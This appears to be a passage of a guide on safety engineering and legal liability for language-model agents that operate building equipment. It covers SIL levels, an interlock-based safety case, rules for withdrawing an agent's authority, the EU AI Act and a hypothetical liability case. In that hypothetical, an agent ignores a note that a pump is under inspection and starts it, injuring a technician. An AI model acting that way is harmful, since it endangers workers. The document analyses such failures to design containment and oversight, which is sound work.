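Functional safety engineering deals with automatic systems meant to prevent harm, such as a flow switch that stops a compressor. Its general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to HSE, engineers rate a safety function that has to act no more than once a year by its chance of failing when needed, and one that has to act more often by its dangerous failures per hour. The table adds the number of trials without a failure that would show a chance of failure below the upper limit for each SIL.

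| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

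Thirty trials without a failure aren't enough for a system to meet SIL 1, because the standards also have requirements for its design, hardware and assessment. *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood* (Ladkin, 2025) cites a 1993 result by Littlewood and Strigini that statistical evaluation can't establish the higher levels, SIL 2 to SIL 4, in advance.

An agent that handles 50 incidents a year with 99% accuracy fails about once every two years. If all its failures were dangerous, that would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, nearly six times the limit even for SIL 1. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, similarly notes that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which is less than the SILs require.

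Safety engineers give ordinary control systems, such as a BMS, little credit for preventing accidents. Under IEC 61511, an owner may claim that such a system reduces a risk by at most a factor of ten, unless the system itself meets the standard. Kenexis, a consultancy whose president helps to write the standard, says an owner probably shouldn't claim even that if a failure of the control system would start the accident. An agent starting a pump while someone is working on it would be such a failure.

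People get only slightly more credit for reliability. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one in 100 at best. The reviewer in the earlier examples does much worse, missing four wrong requests in ten.

Language models don't fit these methods, in which engineers normally write a specification and test the software against it. With machine learning, the training data take the place of the specification, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text explains. Engineers can't test the protection against each risk separately, and data added to fix one problem can change behaviour elsewhere. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Ladkin (2024) concludes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*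 that IEC 61508's techniques can't handle software whose inner workings resist analysis. Ladkin's paper excludes language models from its scope, but they are at least as hard to analyse.

Belliardi (2026), secretary of the international committee on industrial control, also warns in the slides *IEC TC 65* that the inconsistency of language models makes risk hard to quantify and that incidents may not be reproducible. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 excluded AI from controllers that qualify for SIL 2 work through their track record.

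ISO/IEC TS 22440, a standard for AI in functional safety, is being developed in separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Belliardi listed all three as unfinished in May 2026. Comments on the draft examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, had closed in April. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, the requirements will cover AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system.

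Guarding the agent with conventional safety functions suits buildings better and changes what an owner has to prove. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, suggests developing an equivalent of safety integrity levels (SILs) for AI, despite long-standing reservations about SILs. In a building, the owner can apply the existing levels to the interlocks without making any safety claim about the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) takes this approach with cars, where a fixed monitor keeps the AI's output within safe limits whatever happens inside the model.

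The Bureau of Indian Standards text implicitly supports this approach. Engineers have no known way to show that some kinds of AI, probably including language models, are safe. The text provides no way to use such AI in a safety function, or even in a role that affects how often a safety function has to act. Such AI is acceptable only where separation and control prevent it from affecting the safety function. An owner can get close to this by designing the interlock as if every command the agent can send were dangerous.

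### A safety case for starting a standby pump

The claim is that when the duty chilled-water pump stops, the agent may start the standby without sign-off, and that these starts expose no technician to a risk of death above one in a million a year. The argument assumes that the agent never notices when someone is working on the pump. All the figures are invented:

1. The gateway allows at most 50 starts a year.
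2. In one start in 1,000, someone is working on the pump without having isolated it. That happens once in 20 years.
3. One in ten of those starts would kill. If five technicians share the work equally, each faces a risk of 0.1% a year (50 × 0.001 × 0.1 ÷ 5).
4. The protection must therefore reduce the risk 1,000 times. A guard switch, which disconnects the starter when someone removes the cover over the coupling, provides a factor of 100 if it meets SIL 2. A horn that sounds for 15 seconds before each start provides another ten if nine people in ten step back in time.

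Under IEC (2003), owners can combine lower-level systems in this way to meet a higher requirement. The guard switch and the horn should not share a controller or a power supply, so that their failures stay independent.

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed 50 starts | Bench tests in which the gateway refuses the 51st start, by every route |
| Few people work on the pump without isolating it | Isolation records and unannounced checks in the plant room |
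| The guard switch works | A SIL 2 certificate, and a test every six months in which someone removes the cover |
| People react to the horn | Timed drills with the other machines running |
| A missed start does little harm | Tests in which the fallback controller starts the pump after 60 seconds without flow |

Alarms need as much care as safety switches. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* says inspectors expect even protection that reduces a risk by a factor of ten or less to have a clear specification, regular tests and control over changes.

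The agent's own record affects only the cost. After 25 incidents without a wrong decision, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. At that rate, six of the 50 starts would be wrong, at $2,000 each. Sign-off would prevent about $7,200 of that $12,000 in damage a year but cause $50,000 in delays.

The guard switch is the weakest part of the case, because a technician can get hurt without removing the cover, for example by opening the motor's terminal box. Only the horn then protects them, and the risk falls by a factor of ten instead of 1,000. The owner would have to fit switches to the other covers too, or not let the agent start the pump. A switch that technicians have to turn themselves is a poor substitute, since by HSE's typical figure they would forget to turn it one time in ten.

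With two identical pumps, the agent probably shouldn't start the pump if the fallback controller can do it. An agent is more useful where the choice depends on information that a fixed rule doesn't use, such as a work order reporting a leaking seal on pump 3.

### When to withdraw authority

The evidence applies only to the agent, plant and set of sensors it came from. If any of these changes, software should automatically reduce the agent's authority, and only a person should restore it. Until then, the fallback controller keeps the plant running.

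| Event | Authority drops to | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or tool | Recommend only | A new replay and simulation, then a period of sign-off |
| New or altered equipment | Act after sign-off, for actions that affect it | Corrected drawings and a test of the new equipment |
| Sensors that disagree | Recommend only, for actions that rely on them | Recalibration, and a review of decisions based on the bad readings |
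| More overrides by staff | Act after sign-off | An explanation for the increase |
| A near miss | Recommend only, at every site with the same version | An investigation, and a new test based on the incident |

Model updates will probably be the most common of these events, and some will arrive unannounced. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded faults at each update. The new version should pass or fail on the checker's verdict, since harmless differences in wording from the old version are possible. A format change is more likely than a decline in reasoning, and easier for software to detect. If the safety case rests on the interlocks, an update invalidates only the evidence about cost, so the owner may not need another full year of shadow mode.

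Sensor drift is harder to spot. A temperature sensor that drifts by 0.1°C a month never gives a reading that looks wrong, but after a year it is 1.2°C out. An alarm that compares it with a second sensor and sounds at a difference of 0.5°C would catch the drift after five months, provided the second sensor isn't drifting the same way.

The number of overrides varies by chance, so the owner needs a threshold for investigating. If staff normally reverse 2% of the agent's actions, they will reverse four or more in only about 2% of 50-action batches, so four is a reasonable threshold. A fall to zero is also worth investigating, because staff may have stopped checking.

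A near miss should count even if nothing broke, because the agent still ordered a dangerous start that an interlock had to stop. Running the agent again may not reproduce the error, so investigators need a log of what it read and proposed. They should look for near misses in the gateway's records as well as in staff reports, because an engineer who knows that a report will bring back 50 sign-off requests a year has a reason not to write it.

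## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

Workplace safety laws reserve some jobs for competent people, so an agent can't take those jobs over even if its test record is perfect. These laws already bind owners, while the main government guidance on AI in building controls is voluntary and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't start until December 2027. For now the older laws matter most, although they were written with people in mind.

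### Jobs that the law gives to people

The US federal lockout rule (29 CFR 1910.147) normally allows only the employee who padlocked a machine to remove the lock. Before the machine restarts, someone must check that tools have been removed and people are clear. After a breaker trips, 29 CFR 1910.334 prohibits manually re-energising the circuit until someone has established that it is safe to do so. The circuit needs no examination if its design shows that an overload, rather than a fault, caused the trip.

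An owner would be unwise to rely on any argument from a vendor that a command from software isn't "manual", because US employers also have a general duty to protect staff from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them.

Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 require anyone doing a job that needs technical knowledge to prevent danger to have that knowledge or work under suitable supervision. If an agent closed a breaker, a court would probably ask whether the engineer who set the agent's limits knew enough to set them.

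Other building systems have similar duties:

- **Fire protection.** In England and Wales, a "responsible person", usually the employer or whoever controls the building, must keep fire equipment in working order and normally has to appoint competent people to help. US rules vary by place, but many follow the International Fire Code, under which the owner names a coordinator for any fire system that is out of service. An owner who names nobody becomes the coordinator.
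- **Water.** British employers and people in control of premises must appoint a competent person to manage the risk from Legionella. The US has no national Legionella standard for ordinary workplaces, but New York City requires a "qualified person" to draw up or supervise the plan for each cooling tower.
- **Lifts.** In Britain, a competent person must thoroughly examine lifts that carry people at work, normally every six months. In the US, states and cities set the rules, and many require licensed mechanics.

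None of these rules prohibits an agent from reading sensors, drafting plans or calling people, or imposes a general ban on automatic starts. But where a rule requires someone to inspect a machine, an engineer can't meet it by clicking "approve" at a desk.

### What the security agencies advise

CISA and Australia's cyber security agency, with seven partner agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025. It is for owners of critical infrastructure, but its definition of OT includes building management and fire control systems, so it is useful to other building owners too.

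The advice to limit active AI control without a human in the loop is based on safety and the delays that AI can add. CISA also warns that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The guidance doesn't list which actions need a person, and it doesn't require approval of every command. For example, where AI changes the control logic itself, owners can use safety thresholds or a second sensor to decide when a person must step in.

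Owners should also set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. CISA leaves the numbers to the owner, who might choose, for a cooling plant, chilled water above 9°C for five minutes or three rejected commands in an hour.

CISA's testing sequence is a shorter version of the six stages described earlier. Testing starts on purpose-built test equipment, moves to real hardware with no live plant connected, and ends on the working system. CISA doesn't specify a pass mark or a number of trials, so an owner who follows the sequence still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

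The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but doesn't specify which humans. It leaves owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any company that connects or manages the system. One purpose of this agreement is to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

The guidance is voluntary, but an injured person's lawyer may cite it in court as evidence of what a careful owner would have done. A contract or insurance policy can also make parts of it binding.

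### When the EU treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. A building agent can count as high-risk because of the infrastructure it protects or the product it controls.

The infrastructure route covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

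This route applies only if a government has designated the deployer as a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of draft EU guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same fire alarm agent could therefore be high-risk at one cloud company but not at another that has not been designated. An ordinary office block that runs its own heating is very unlikely to qualify.

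The product route applies regardless of who the owner is. It covers AI that serves as a safety component of a lift, a gas appliance, pressure equipment or another regulated product, if that product needs an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include AI supplied later as an update, an add-on or a remote service, as most building agents are. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that machinery is now treated separately, and that the Commission has to write the AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply from August 2028.

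Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified in July. An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for efficiency, comfort or automation isn't one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table gives examples from the draft guidelines and from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft cases.

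| AI system | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | High-risk | It directly protects people and the building |
| Pressure sensing in a drinking-water supply | High-risk | It is a safety component of the supply |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | The decisions concern critical functions |
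| Outage warnings to a grid control room | Not high-risk | An operator decides what to do, and other safeguards exist |
| Managing trouble tickets for digital infrastructure | Not high-risk | It has no direct safety function |
| Tuning a household gas appliance, where failure could produce carbon monoxide | Safety component | Its failure endangers people, although its purpose is efficiency |
| Scheduling household heating | Not a safety component | Its failure causes discomfort or higher bills |

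The two grid examples are hard to tell apart, since both systems detect anomalies and inform people. But the outage tool falls outside the high-risk class partly because it can't act by itself. An owner who lets an agent act instead of only recommending may therefore also change the agent's legal class. Independent interlocks make a high-risk classification less likely. The Commission leaves a maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class because the existing safety systems keep working without it.

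Owners can also take on the provider's duties by accident. Suppose a vendor sells an agent for booking contractors, and the owner connects it to the burner controls of a gas boiler. If that new purpose makes the system high-risk, the owner becomes its provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the vendor must then supply documents, information on known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. But according to the European Commission, a vendor that advertises a high-risk use can't avoid its own duties by excluding that use in its terms of service.

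These guidelines date from May 2026, before the amendment became law, and no final version seems to have appeared. Even a final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Does the Act require sign-off?

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, and that requirement has exceptions.

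For everything else, oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override it and stop it in a safe state. In a server hall, the stop button therefore has to hand control to the fallback controller instead of switching off the cooling. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone is unlikely to help tired approvers catch many more errors.

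A provider could therefore decide that monitoring and a stop button are enough for operating a standby pump, but that a more dangerous action needs human sign-off. Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one of the technical standards meant to help providers comply had come out by then. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on the standards.

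A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new language model counts as such a change, and a building agent may get one twice a year. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which matters for public hospitals. Every organisation in the EU that uses AI at work, high-risk or not, already has to help its staff understand the technology.

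### One wrong start, four companies

Suppose the owner of an office building in Manchester buys an agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's language model. A facilities contractor runs the plant. One of the contractor's technicians stops pump 2 and takes off its guard for a quick look without isolating the pump. The contractor bypassed the guard switch months ago because it kept tripping. The vendor changed the model last week without telling anyone, and the new version ignores a note that pump 2 is under inspection. The agent starts the pump, and the technician loses a hand.

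The contractor is probably most to blame. As the employer, it owed the technician a safe system of work, and it had disabled the switch that would have prevented the injury.

**The owner** can't avoid responsibility just by hiring a contractor. British employers must also protect people they don't employ, as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1996 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of the chemical company Associated Octel after a contractor's worker was badly burned while repairing a tank. The repair was part of Octel's own business, even though another firm was doing it. A court could well treat an agent's control of the owner's pumps the same way. The owner's best defence would be evidence of careful limits and tests, including regular checks of the guard switch.

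**The vendor** may have broken its contract by changing the model unannounced, and the technician could sue it for negligence. In the EU, the technician may not have to prove carelessness, because a new product liability directive explicitly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the technician would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive excludes damage to property used only for business, so an owner would have to claim for a wrecked pump another way, such as under the contract. British law is less clear about software, because the 1987 act on defective products doesn't say whether it covers software supplied on its own.

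**The model developer** is the hardest to hold liable, because it may never have known its model would start pumps, and the vendor chose, connected and tested the model. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the developer must give the vendor. Such an agreement would help establish what each company knew, but the Act doesn't make it the basis for deciding who pays.

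An AI agent can't be a defendant. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

In the US, the technician would normally receive workers' compensation and be unable to sue the employer, so the owner and the vendor would be the more likely defendants.

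### What contracts, insurance and logs can settle

Companies can agree by contract how to share the cost, but a low cap on one company's liability leaves the others to pay more. Suppose the court awards the technician £2 million and divides the blame 50% to the contractor, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the owner. In England the technician can collect the whole sum from any one of them. If the owner pays, it can recover £1 million from the contractor and would expect £600,000 from the vendor. But if the vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, say £60,000, and the court enforces the cap, the owner ends up paying £940,000 instead of £400,000.

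CISA recommends that contracts require the vendor to give details of every AI feature and of where the models run, and to warn the owner when it learns that its AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action. The owner should also be able to switch AI features off. Because of the Manchester case, the contract should also bar the vendor from changing the model without notice. A contract can't remove the companies' criminal duties, and in England it can't exclude a company's liability to a person injured by its negligence.

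Insurance can pay compensation, though not criminal fines. British employers must insure against injuries to their own staff, so the contractor should have cover. The owner and the vendor may have gaps in theirs, because cyber policies often exclude bodily injury, and since January 2026 Verisk's standard US policy wordings have let insurers exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. An owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers an injury caused by an agent's command. English law also requires a business to tell the insurer any facts that matter to it before buying or renewing a policy, and the use of an agent that can start machinery is probably one of them.

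Good logs can settle many arguments about what happened. In the Manchester case, they could show the note the agent read, the model version, the time of the command and the lack of any signal from the guard switch. They can't show whether the technician had meant to isolate the pump. If someone had approved the start, the logs would record the click but not whether that person had read the request. The owner should keep its own copy, because the vendor may become an opposing party in the case. It should also keep the logs for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers of high-risk systems, since an injured person in England usually has three years to sue.

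No reported judgment seems to deal with an injury caused by a language-model agent running building equipment. Courts have yet to decide whether a hurried approval shifts blame from the vendor to the approver, or whether an owner takes reasonable care by relying on human sign-off known to miss many errors. Until they do, engineers who have to approve an agent's actions should ask their employer who would pay for their legal defence.
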